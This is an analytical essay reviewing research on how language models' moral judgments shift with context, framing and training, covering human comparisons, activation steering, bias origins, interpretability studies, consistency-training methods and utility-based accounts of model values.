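In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer ran this test with their Contextual MoralChoice dataset. They started from the 680 hard scenarios in MoralChoice and kept those in which exactly one of the two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill". GPT-4o rewrote the scenarios in up to three ways, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. This left 302 scenarios, 108 of which have all three variations.

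In one scenario, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The first variation states explicitly that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The second makes the suffering vivid with a recording of "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help". The third replaces the hostages with "your family".

The contextual preference shift is the change in the probability that a model chooses the rule-breaking action:

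$$\text{CPS}^{(v)}(x) = p(a^{*} \mid v(x)) - p(a^{*} \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the plain scenario, *v*(*x*) is the altered one, and *a*\* is the action that breaks the rule. Each probability is an average over 60 answers, ten for each of the six question forms that Scherrer and colleagues used. Suppose a model kills the leader in 18 of 60 answers when the hostages are strangers and in 27 of 60 when they are family. The shift is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, although the model still usually refuses.

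Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1. Nearly all became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. The table shows average shifts in percentage points for models on the 108 scenarios with all three variations and for people on 20 scenarios.

| Respondents | Consequences made explicit | Suffering made vivid | Stranger replaced by family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (3 models) | 7.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
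| OpenAI (4) | 10.1 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Meta (4) | 8.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Alibaba (4) | 12.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek (3) | 9.5 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Mistral and derivatives (4) | 13.0 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| All 22 models | 10.4 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |

In the plain scenarios, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule, but how strictly a model did so on average had no clear effect on how much the variations shifted its answers. Reasoning changed GPT-5.1's three shifts by no more than 1.5 points, but it reduced the shift for consequences in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, from 17.5 points to 11.6.

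All three variations favour breaking the rule, so a model that leaned towards whichever side had more text supporting it would produce much the same shifts. The consequence and suffering variations add 10 to 12 words on average, and the experiment had no morally irrelevant passage of similar length for comparison, a gap that Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge. Adding a variation that favours keeping the rule would also help, for example by making the gang leader the reader's brother. A model that responded to family ties should then become less likely to choose to kill him.

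### People and models on the same scenarios

132 people answered 20 of the scenarios, and each person saw only one version of a given scenario. In the plain versions, they chose the rule-breaking action 57% of the time, more often than most of the models did. Context about family shifted their choices most, followed by suffering and then consequences, whereas most models' choices shifted most in response to consequences.

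The order of the three effects in people is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals largely overlap. The intervals run from 4 to 13 points for consequences, 4 to 18 for suffering and 5 to 19 for family. The instructions also told participants to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that consequences call for slower reasoning than suffering or family does. If so, these instructions would have weakened the effect of consequences. Most participants were Europeans under 35, and other groups may weigh family differently.

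The 20 scenarios covered only four moral rules: do not kill, do not break the law, do not deprive people of freedom, and do your duty. But the choice of rules doesn't seem to explain the difference, because on three of the four, the models' average shift across the full dataset was still largest for consequences.

### Do the same cases move?

To compare people and models case by case, Sauter and Schirmer ranked the 20 scenarios by how far people shifted and by how far each model shifted. They calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The table gives six examples. "Agreement on plain scenarios" is the share of scenarios on which the model and the human majority were in the same class (for breaking the rule, against it, or close to evenly divided).

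| Model | Agreement on plain scenarios | Consequences | Suffering | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Averaged over all 22 models, the correlations are 0.20 for consequences, 0.13 for suffering and 0.18 for family. With only 20 scenarios, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be clearly different from zero, and only six of the 66 individual correlations do. All six are positive, so there may be some real resemblance, but it is weak.

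The survey's small size would weaken the correlations even if models tracked people well. Only about 33 people saw each version of a scenario, so chance alone would give the measured human shifts a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. The published figures imply that the standard deviation of these shifts across scenarios was 11 points for consequences, 15 for suffering and 16 for family. For consequences, nearly all of the variation between scenarios may be chance, so even a model with exactly the right shifts could show a correlation close to zero. For suffering and family, chance accounts for a little under half of the variance, and such a model should show a correlation of about 0.75. The models' average correlations were far lower, at 0.13 and 0.18, so models probably do shift on different scenarios than people do, at least for these two variations.

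A model that agrees with people on the plain scenarios may not shift its judgments as they do when context is added. Two respondents who would each kill the gang leader 30% of the time may react differently when they learn that the hostages are family. OpenHermes, a small model built on Mistral 7B, agreed with people on only 35% of the plain scenarios but had the highest correlation for suffering of any model. GPT-4.1 agreed on 50%, but its correlation for consequences was slightly negative.

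Across Sauter and Schirmer's 22 models, agreement on plain scenarios correlates at about 0.6 with the average of a model's three shift correlations, so they go too far in calling the two kinds of agreement largely detached. Some of this link may be arithmetic. If people and a model both choose the rule-breaking action 90% of the time, neither has much room to shift further, so their shifts will look alike.

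Post-training seems to affect which cases change a model's judgments. OpenHermes, Zephyr and Mistral's own assistant share a base model, but their correlations with people for suffering are 0.61, 0.22 and −0.01, respectively.

Some mismatches between models and people are too large to be noise in the models' answers. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the harm a ban would prevent shifted people's answers moderately, but it moved some models from never choosing the rule-breaking action to always choosing it. A mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" had the same effect on some GPT and Claude models. But when a scenario about assisted death described the patient's agony, most models' answers hardly changed, although people's answers shifted. Models' answers also barely changed when a scenario included an explicit command, such as a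 military order to stand down while civilians were in danger. Sauter and Schirmer attribute this rigidity to safety training and to training models to follow instructions. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The gap between the two kinds of agreement is clearer when the facts change more. In Schröder and colleagues' experiment with altered scenarios, four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 for the original texts, but at 0.46 to 0.64 for the altered ones. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points on a nine-point scale, and the models' by 0.4 to 1.3. When a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, the average human rating fell from +2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from +3.86 to +3.81.

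One of the four models was Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments. It tracked people's judgments of the altered texts no better than ordinary Llama did (0.61 against 0.64). The altered sentences were often strange, however, so a model might misread "rightfully" as "wrongfully" and still weigh guilt and innocence much as people do.

### Turning the shift up and down

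Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes a prompt. Sauter and Schirmer used activations to control the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They subtracted the activations for each plain scenario from those for its altered version and averaged the differences over 106 scenarios, giving more weight to scenarios where the alteration had made the model more willing to break the rule. Then they multiplied this average by a factor α, ranging from −5 to 5, and added the result to the activations while the model processed 32 new scenarios.

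Each step up in α raised the shift by 2.2 points for consequences, 2.6 for suffering and 1.7 for family. At α = −5 the shifts disappeared or reversed, and at α = 5 they reached about 14 to 20 points. The model's scores on tests of general ability fell by only 1 to 3 points.

The researchers could therefore set the size of the shift, but they may not have found what makes the model sensitive to context. When they added the same averages to plain scenarios, rule-breaking rose at almost the same rate, by 2.0 to 2.8 points per step. Sauter and Schirmer treat this as simulating the missing context. But a control for sensitivity to suffering should have little effect in a scenario that describes no suffering. A simpler explanation is that they found a general willingness to break rules, which their weighting would tend to select.

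Other experiments give more reason for caution about results from one model and one direction in its activations. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, found that steering one component of expressed empathy also changed the others. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, built detectors for a model's willingness to put human needs ahead of its task. The detectors worked almost perfectly within each of three models, but detectors from different models agreed little with each other.

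Even a perfectly specific control would apply the same adjustment to every scenario. A developer could use it to match people's average shift for family, but the model would be no better at identifying when family matters and would still shift on the wrong cases.

### Two other comparisons with people

In *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues had already examined more than overall agreement. They took 62 moral stories from four psychology papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. Experts labelled features of the stories, such as whether the victim would have died anyway. The researchers estimated each feature's effect as the average approval of stories with it minus the average approval of stories without it.

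GPT-4's answers matched people's most often, but on only 42% of the stories, with answers classed as yes, no or divided. People approved more of harm as a side effect than of harm as a means, but no model showed this preference clearly. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 were, like people, less likely to approve of personal force. People were also more likely to approve of an act that saved the person acting, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned towards acts that benefited only others. Nie and colleagues point out that developers may prefer the models' answers on this last point.

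Overall agreement could improve without any sign of finer judgment. Adding the sentence "James is a consequentialist" to the prompt raised one GPT-3.5 model's agreement from 32% to 40%. All of these models are long out of date. The method also compares different stories, so the apparent effect of a feature may come from something else in the stories that have it. Contextual MoralChoice avoids this weakness.

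*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 dilemmas that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. In one, a hospital director can take his son off a ventilator to save five other patients. About 55% of people accepted this, and so did both models. When taking the son off the ventilator would not save the five, both models and most people refused.

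In two further versions, the choice was whether to move the sick son to a better hospital, where he might infect the nurses. If the infection would not kill them, most people and ChatGPT approved of the move, but Claude rejected it, citing public health. If it could kill them, both models rejected the move, while 47% of people would have moved him. This fits the pattern in Contextual MoralChoice, in which people gave more weight to family than models did.

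The evidence is limited, though. The results list a single choice per model for each question, so they can't show whether a model was as divided as people were. Answers also sometimes changed between versions of a model. ChatGPT 4 and 5 made the same choice 82% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 did so 71% of the time.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of kinship either. Another dilemma has a young man on the ventilator instead of the director's son, and around half of people rated removing him "not at all moral". But this dilemma also used a rating scale and added a less direct option, reducing the man's oxygen. Those changes could explain why people seemed more protective of the stranger than of the son, and why ChatGPT accepted removing the son but rated removing the young man only 2 out of 7.

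### Which of the three changes is a reason?

Whether models should shift their judgments as people do depends on whether each change gives a real reason to judge differently. Replacing strangers with family changes the facts, but philosophers have long debated whether people owe more to those close to them (Marshall and Wilks, 2024, *Does Distance Matter?*). A strictly impartial model might deliberately give family no extra weight. The model's role matters too. Someone advising a parent may reasonably consider the parent's special duties, while someone allocating hospital beds should probably ignore such duties.

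In the consequence variation, killing the gang leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The possibility of preventing deaths is mostly clear from the plain version, so stating it is closer to a change of emphasis. The possibility of preventing further crimes is new information and another reason to act. The models' largest average shift therefore combines a response to reasons with something close to a framing effect, and the experiment can't separate them.

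Vivid description is the hardest to classify. Suffering is morally relevant, and a detailed account can reveal how severe it is. But anyone who reads about a kidnapping can infer that the hostages are terrified, so the screams on the recording add little information and mainly draw attention to one side. Research on charitable giving suggests that such attention can be a poor guide to need. In experiments described in *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), people donated most after reading about a single child named Rokia, and adding statistics to a victim's story reduced donations even though the statistics showed that more people needed help. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, reports that language models also favour identifiable victims, and that alignment and reasoning can amplify the effect.

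An experimenter could separate the two roles of vivid description by stating the same suffering in plain words. If "the hostages are terrified and in pain" moved verdicts as much as the screams did, respondents would be reacting to the suffering itself. Any additional effect of the screams would be framing. The experimenter could also describe the gang leader's death just as vividly, since a reader moved by the hostages' fear but not by his has weighed only the suffering the author chose to describe. If most of the human shift for suffering were framing, the models' smaller average shift would count in their favour.

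## Where does the instability come from, and can training remove it?

A bias can enter a language model during pretraining, which produces the base model, or during post-training. Developers can change the demonstrations and ratings used in post-training fairly easily, but a bias rooted in pretraining may remain after such changes. Two experiments on this question seem to have opposite results.

### One model before and after chat training

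In their first three studies, Cheung and colleagues found that chat models favour inaction (omission bias) and the answer "no" (yes-no bias) more than people do. In Study 4, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which was trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong forms of both biases, while the other two did not.

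Centaur also had extra training but did not acquire the biases, so the content of the chat training seems to matter. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that efforts to align the model with what "the company and its users considered good behavior" had induced the biases. The abstract of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, the earlier version of the paper, says only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

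Ratings are a poor way to catch contradictions. Someone who rates a chatbot's advice to stay on a call doesn't see what it would have advised if the user had reversed the question, so they can't penalize contradictory advice. Maier argues that developers need tests from cognitive psychology as well as ratings. 404 Media quotes the paper's claim that the intuitions of laypeople and researchers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

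This explains why ratings might fail to remove a bias, but not why they would create one. Perhaps raters reward caution, and the model learns to reject whatever the user proposes. Huang's results count against that idea for at least one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which strongly favored the word "no" but showed no clear preference for rejecting a proposal when letters stood for the answers.

The base model's lack of bias is also hard to interpret. In Huang's formula, the same pull produces a smaller bias in a less decisive model. With a stance of zero and a pull *m* of −0.4, the bias is −0.58 if the model is fairly decisive (*s* = 0.3), but only −0.10 if *s* is 2, because the answers then stay close to 50/50 whatever the question. A base model's answers may well follow this second pattern, and chat training could then have exposed an existing pull by making them more decisive. A base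 model that firmly endorsed some actions and firmly rejected others, but showed no bias on the cases in between, would be much better evidence that chat training created the pull.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) traced biases by a different method, using two base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The original developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of single-turn tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model three times on each collection, with a different random seed each time. The seed affects the order of the examples and the starting values of the parameters being trained.

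They then tested the models for 32 biases, including framing, loss aversion and status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are). Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one likely to trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the share should exceed 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answer shifted as people's typically do.

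Each model therefore has a list of 32 scores. If biases come from pretraining, models with the same base should have similar lists. If they come from fine-tuning, models trained on the same collection should. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which for a single model is

$$\frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}},\, d_{\text{other}})}$$

where *d*<sub>own</sub> is the model's average distance from the rest of its group and *d*<sub>other</sub> is its average distance from the other group. The average score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base, 0.028 when they grouped them by fine-tuning data and 0.014 when they grouped them at random. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

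The base model therefore matters more than the choice of fine-tuning collection, but the models group only loosely by base. A perfect silhouette score is 1, and models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base (average distances of 1.18 and 1.33). OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the text they learned from may not explain all of this difference.

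Some biases also varied with the random seed and were close to zero with one seed but much stronger with another. When the researchers repeated the original fine-tuning and averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the developers' own models. Study 4 used a single chat version of Llama, and another training run might have produced somewhat different biases.

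### How both results can be true

Itzhak and colleagues also report scores on three tests from before and after the original fine-tuning. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes. Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and they scored it separately for valid and invalid arguments.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
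|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Five of the six base scores are close to zero, and all six grow in size after fine-tuning. But on the first two tests, fine-tuning pushed OLMo and T5 in opposite directions, and when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the collections, most of the models kept the direction of their base. They suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning then brings out. They assume this latent bias rather than observe it, though the swap is some evidence for it. A researcher who only compared each model before and after fine-tuning would instead conclude, like Cheung and colleagues, that fine-tuning causes the biases.

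The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. Study 4 measures how strong a bias is before and after chat training, while Itzhak and colleagues measure which models resemble each other afterwards. Their method could not detect a bias that all fine-tuning produces. If both collections had pushed every model equally towards "no", all the lists would have shifted together and the grouping would have stayed the same.

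Itzhak and colleagues also studied different biases, ones familiar from research on people, mostly in scenarios such as a manager's decision at a semiconductor company. Status quo bias is close to omission bias, but the yes-no bias occurs mainly in models. Their main experiment varied only the demonstrations, whereas Maier points to training on people's judgments of what makes a good reply as the cause. The evidence so far suggests that post-training brings out the yes-no bias, but it doesn't show whether the base model determines the bias's direction. Applying the same chat training to several base models and then asking each one moral questions in both directions would help to settle this.

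### The most active neurons in a trolley dilemma

Researchers can also look for the source of the instability in a model's internal activity. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave a small chat model 54 moral prompts. They used Transluce, a platform with AI-written descriptions of what each neuron (a single unit of the network) responds to. For each prompt, they ranked the active neurons by strength and counted those with descriptions related to ethics.

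About 5% of the listed neurons had such descriptions. The highest-ranked of these was typically third on trolley prompts and ninth on the others. Several of the most active neurons instead had descriptions that matched the setting (rails, levers or software).

Dasdan and colleagues tested 31 versions of the trolley dilemma that changed either the mechanism that diverts the trolley or the identity of the people on the tracks. They compared the eight most active neurons in each version with those in the standard lever case. Changing the mechanism altered this list slightly more on average than changing the people did (a distance of 262 against 233). Making the one person a sibling altered it least (108) and replacing the lever with a hypnotic trigger altered it most (423), although many people would consider the sibling more morally relevant.

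Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary selects a family of features, such as medical, legal or mathematical, and that the model then reaches its answer within that frame. If so, changing incidental words could change the verdict. But they also list other explanations. Neurons that respond to levers will be active whenever the prompt mentions a lever, whether or not they affect the verdict. Medical knowledge may be a proper part of judging a medical dilemma. The model may also just be comparing five deaths with one, whatever the mechanism.

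Dasdan and colleagues make clear that their audit can't show which of these explanations is right. They didn't alter any neurons to see whether the verdict changed, didn't test paraphrases, and kept only one response per prompt. They also didn't include matched prompts on non-moral subjects, so there is no baseline for judging whether 5% is high or low. The activity scores combine neuron activity from reading the prompt and from writing the reply, so an "ethics" neuron may have been responding to the model's own moral language. The audit provides a hypothesis about framing and a set of prompts for testing it, but no evidence that framing works this way.

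### Moral content, or the word "morally"?

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did intervene. They studied seven base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, along with their chat versions. Each test used two short phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, each followed by "is morally". The model's next word shows which version it judges better.

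The researchers looked for the attention heads that carry this judgment. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to later ones. They ran each model on two versions of a phrase, copied a head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. In each model, they found ten heads that seemed to carry the moral judgment.

A head that seems to respond to moral content might instead respond to any judgment of conduct, or just to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues therefore wrote new pairs, some about morality and others about prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. They had five people check the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and kept 227. For each kind of pair, they calculated the ten heads' share of the total effect of all heads. The ratio of the share for moral pairs to the share for other pairs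 was 1.00 when the prompt included "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it did not (0.84 to 0.96).

The same heads are thus equally involved when the models judge a theft, a rude remark or a risky shortcut. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing these heads reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, whereas removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

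Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Most features that had seemed moral responded mainly to the word "morally" or "ethically" and much less to what the phrase was about. The models did represent which standard applied. When asked what kind of matter a phrase described, they chose the same category as the annotators 81% to 92% of the time. But removing the information about the standard from one layer weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

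The ten heads behaved similarly in base and chat models, which suggests that the basic mechanism for evaluation comes from pretraining. This doesn't conflict with Study 4, because Liga and colleagues gave the chat models plain text to complete, and biases that depend on the chat format might not appear there. If a model uses one general pathway to judge everything as good or bad, wording that merely makes an outcome sound better could affect the verdict through the same heads as a moral reason. Liga and colleagues did not test framing, so this is a guess. Still, it is a reason to doubt any method that steers a model with "moral" features without checking what those features respond to.

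### Rewarding good arguments

Training can make moral verdicts more consistent. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026, *Consistency Is Not Validity*) hoped that teaching a model to argue well would also improve its judgment. They used Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google, and 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables*. A logic program checked that the two duties in each dilemma could not both be met.

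For each training prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then judged all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The training rewarded the arguments that won most often.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four chosen examples in the prompt, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
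| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice that avoids a direct answer | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the accepted moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

The trained model was more direct and less affected by the order of the options. But it accepted the user's framing more often, still tended to side with whoever told the story, and did slightly worse on fables. It also used "must" and "should" more and "because" less, so it sounded more certain while giving fewer explicit reasons. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict accepts the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one.

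Greater decisiveness could explain the whole fall in flips. A model with no order effect that picked its favoured option just over 92% of the time on every scenario would still flip 14.3% of the time by chance. If training made it pick that option just under 97% of the time, the flip rate would fall to 6.6%. Ruling this out would require comparing the flip rate with the noise floor both before and after training.

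The improvement in consistency also didn't extend to comparing arguments written by people. The trained model's preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

The framing result is less secure than the change from 5.2% to 7.5% suggests, because the model scored its own replies. A larger model rescored them and found a rise of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0), but the two models often disagreed about individual replies. The researchers also used a single small model and trained each variant only once, but the same split between consistency and judgment appeared in two other variants, one of them trained on invented dilemmas.

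With four well-chosen examples in the prompt, the model flipped less often than it did after training and sided with the narrator much less. But it also accepted the user's framing in 29% of replies and called 32 clear-cut scenarios unresolvable, up from 5. A developer who tested only the order of options would have missed these problems and preferred the examples to training.

### Anchoring a model to its own values

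In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) targeted framing directly with a benchmark of 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting personal duties. They reframed these decisions by emphasising a particular value, describing consequences as immediate or distant, or making an option more vivid. Each reframing favoured the option the model had originally rejected.

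Their remedy, VALIGN, starts by asking the model what values it uses to make decisions. The researchers record its activations about two thirds of the way through its layers and extract a direction *w* that represents those values. They also compare activations for plain and reframed versions of the same decisions to find the four directions, *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>4</sub>, along which vividness and timing change them most. When the model makes a decision, they replace its activations *h* with

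$$h' = h + \alpha w - \sum_{i=1}^{4}\bigl[(h+\alpha w)\cdot v_i\bigr]\,v_i .$$

The first addition pushes the model towards its stated values, with α setting the strength. The sum then removes any component along the four framing directions. VALIGN also instructs the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to let core values guide its judgment.

The table gives flip rates for three small models. The paraphrase column is a simple average over the three types of framing, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

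| Model | Reframed | Plain paraphrase | Reframed, told to be objective | Reframed, values instruction only | Reframed, full VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20% | 50.7% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 16% | 52.3% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 18% | 53.1% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

VALIGN reduced flips in all three models, but the instruction alone produced almost all of the reduction in Qwen and about half of it in Llama. When Hwang and colleagues left out the push towards the model's values, flips in Llama rose from 12.8% to 28.7% for value framing but hardly changed for timing and vividness. When they kept the push but did not remove the framing directions, flips for timing rose to 45.6%, well above the 30.2% without any remedy, so parts of the method can do harm when used without the rest.

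Llama's final rate of 13.2% is below the 20% that plain paraphrases caused without VALIGN, so the method probably made the model more consistent in general, as well as less sensitive to framing.

Telling the models to be objective made their answers change much more often, and so did asking them to reason first, which raised Qwen's rate to 58.3%. On a question with two options, answers unrelated to the original ones would differ from them half the time, so rates near 50% suggest that these prompts disrupted the models' choices altogether rather than making the models more sensitive to framing. Reasoning reduced the largest yes-no biases in the newer models Huang tested, so the result for these small models may not generalise.

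In a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, VALIGN lowered the flip rate, the share of decisions that reframing reversed, from 86.1% to 38.2%. The starting figure is hard to interpret because the much smaller Llama changed fewer than a third of its decisions.

Some of the flips may have been reasonable. In one of the researchers' examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". This removes the claim that the ideology is harmful, which is a good reason to be less willing to censor the post. Another rewording changes "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading", which adds the claim that censorship would work. A language model rated the rewrites highly for keeping the facts, and its ratings agreed fairly well with people's, but these examples show that a rewrite can pass that check and still change a reason for or against censoring the post.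 If VALIGN makes a model ignore such changes, a lower flip rate may partly reflect worse judgment.

### Consistent and still wrong

Suppose each moral case has a right answer, and that the answer is the same in two wordings. Let *F* be the share of cases in which a model gives opposite verdicts, and *W* the share in which it is wrong both times. Opposite verdicts contain exactly one error, so the average error rate is

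$$E = \frac{F}{2} + W.$$

Training for consistency lowers *F*. Its effect on *E* depends on which verdict the model consistently gives after training in the cases that used to flip. The table shows a hypothetical model whose flip rate falls from 14% to 6%, similar to the drop after training on arguments.

| | Right in both wordings | Opposite verdicts | Wrong in both wordings | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
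| Before training | 60% | 14% | 26% | 33% |
| After, if it settles on the right verdicts | 68% | 6% | 26% | 29% |
| After, if it settles on either verdict equally often | 64% | 6% | 30% | 33% |
| After, if it settles on the wrong verdicts | 60% | 6% | 34% | 37% |

A reward for consistency alone scores the last three rows equally and would give a perfect score to a model that always recommends doing nothing. Reducing flips is still worthwhile, since a model that flips in 14% of cases can't be right more than 93% of the time. But a model that flips in 6% of cases could still have any error rate from 3% to 97%.

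Centaur shows that a model can lack a bias without having better judgment. It lacked the chat model's strong yes-no bias, but on Schröder and colleagues' altered scenarios it tracked people's judgments no better than ordinary Llama did.

Greater consistency can also hide errors. Users who ask a question in two ways and get opposite answers learn that they shouldn't rely on either, but they get no such warning when the model is wrong both times. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues note that consistency checks would miss their model's greater willingness to accept a user's framing. Dentella and colleagues point out that people increasingly learn from text that models write, so a consistent error could spread widely.

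A better training signal would reward a model for keeping its verdict when only the wording changes and for revising it when a relevant fact does. To build one, someone has to decide which changes are relevant, because a consistency score can't determine that. For the post about harmful ideology, they would have to decide whether "contested" is just another way to describe the same post or a reason to leave it up.

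## Is there a stable moral view beneath the changing answers?

"Moral view" can mean several things, and a language model may have one in some senses but not in others. A system with a view on assisted suicide, for example, should give much the same answer each time someone asks, whether it responds in a paragraph or on a rating scale. Its judgments should be consistent with one another, so if it judges killing worse than theft and theft worse than lying, it should also judge killing worse than lying. It should revise a verdict when the reasons change. If it also takes actions, they should match its verdicts.

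A system can meet some of these requirements and fail others. A program that always answers "no" is perfectly repeatable, but it reverses its position whenever someone reverses the question. A program that calls whichever act comes later in the alphabet worse never contradicts itself, but its verdicts depend only on the acts' names. A hypocrite meets every requirement except the last, because he doesn't act on the views he states.

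Models are reasonably consistent when asked the same question repeatedly. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues had six models rate the wrongness of 90 short scenarios five times in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026). Reliability ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The stances that models gave on rating scales in Huang's study were also fairly steady across wordings. The other requirements are harder to meet.

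### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the main case for stable values in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order. In this kind of research, a model "prefers" the outcome it chooses more often.

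Mazeika and colleagues then looked for utilities, numbers that represent how much a model values each outcome. In their formula, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_x-u_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}}\right)$$

where *u* is an outcome's average utility, *s*² is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve.

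Suppose a model chooses $10,000 over a car 84% of the time, and the car over $1,000 84% of the time. If every *s*² is 0.5, the denominator equals 1, and each gap in utility must be about 1, because Φ(1) is 0.84. Utilities of 2 for the $10,000, 1 for the car and 0 for the $1,000 would fit. The calculation didn't use the choice between $10,000 and $1,000, but these utilities predict that the model will choose the $10,000 98% of the time, because Φ(2) is 0.98. If it does so only half the time, the utilities describe its choices badly.

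Mazeika and colleagues tested such predictions on comparisons they had left out of the calculation, and found that they were more accurate for more capable models. Cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, occurred in less than 1% of triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. The largest models also named the option with the highest utility in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or relabelled the options.

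This is strong evidence that the choices are not mostly noise. But few of the published examples concern right and wrong, and many of the comparisons are easy. Any good predictor of human writing should rank a free kayak above an asteroid that devastates the Earth. A utility function also describes the order of someone's choices without explaining it, and one would fit the alphabetical program perfectly.

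Averaging over both orders also hides some disagreement. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever was labelled A. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that choosing A in both orders indicates indifference when the model has to choose, and show that treating it this way improves the predictions. But an ordinary bias towards the letter A would produce the same pattern, because it would determine the answer only when the choice was close.

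### When models may answer "no preference"

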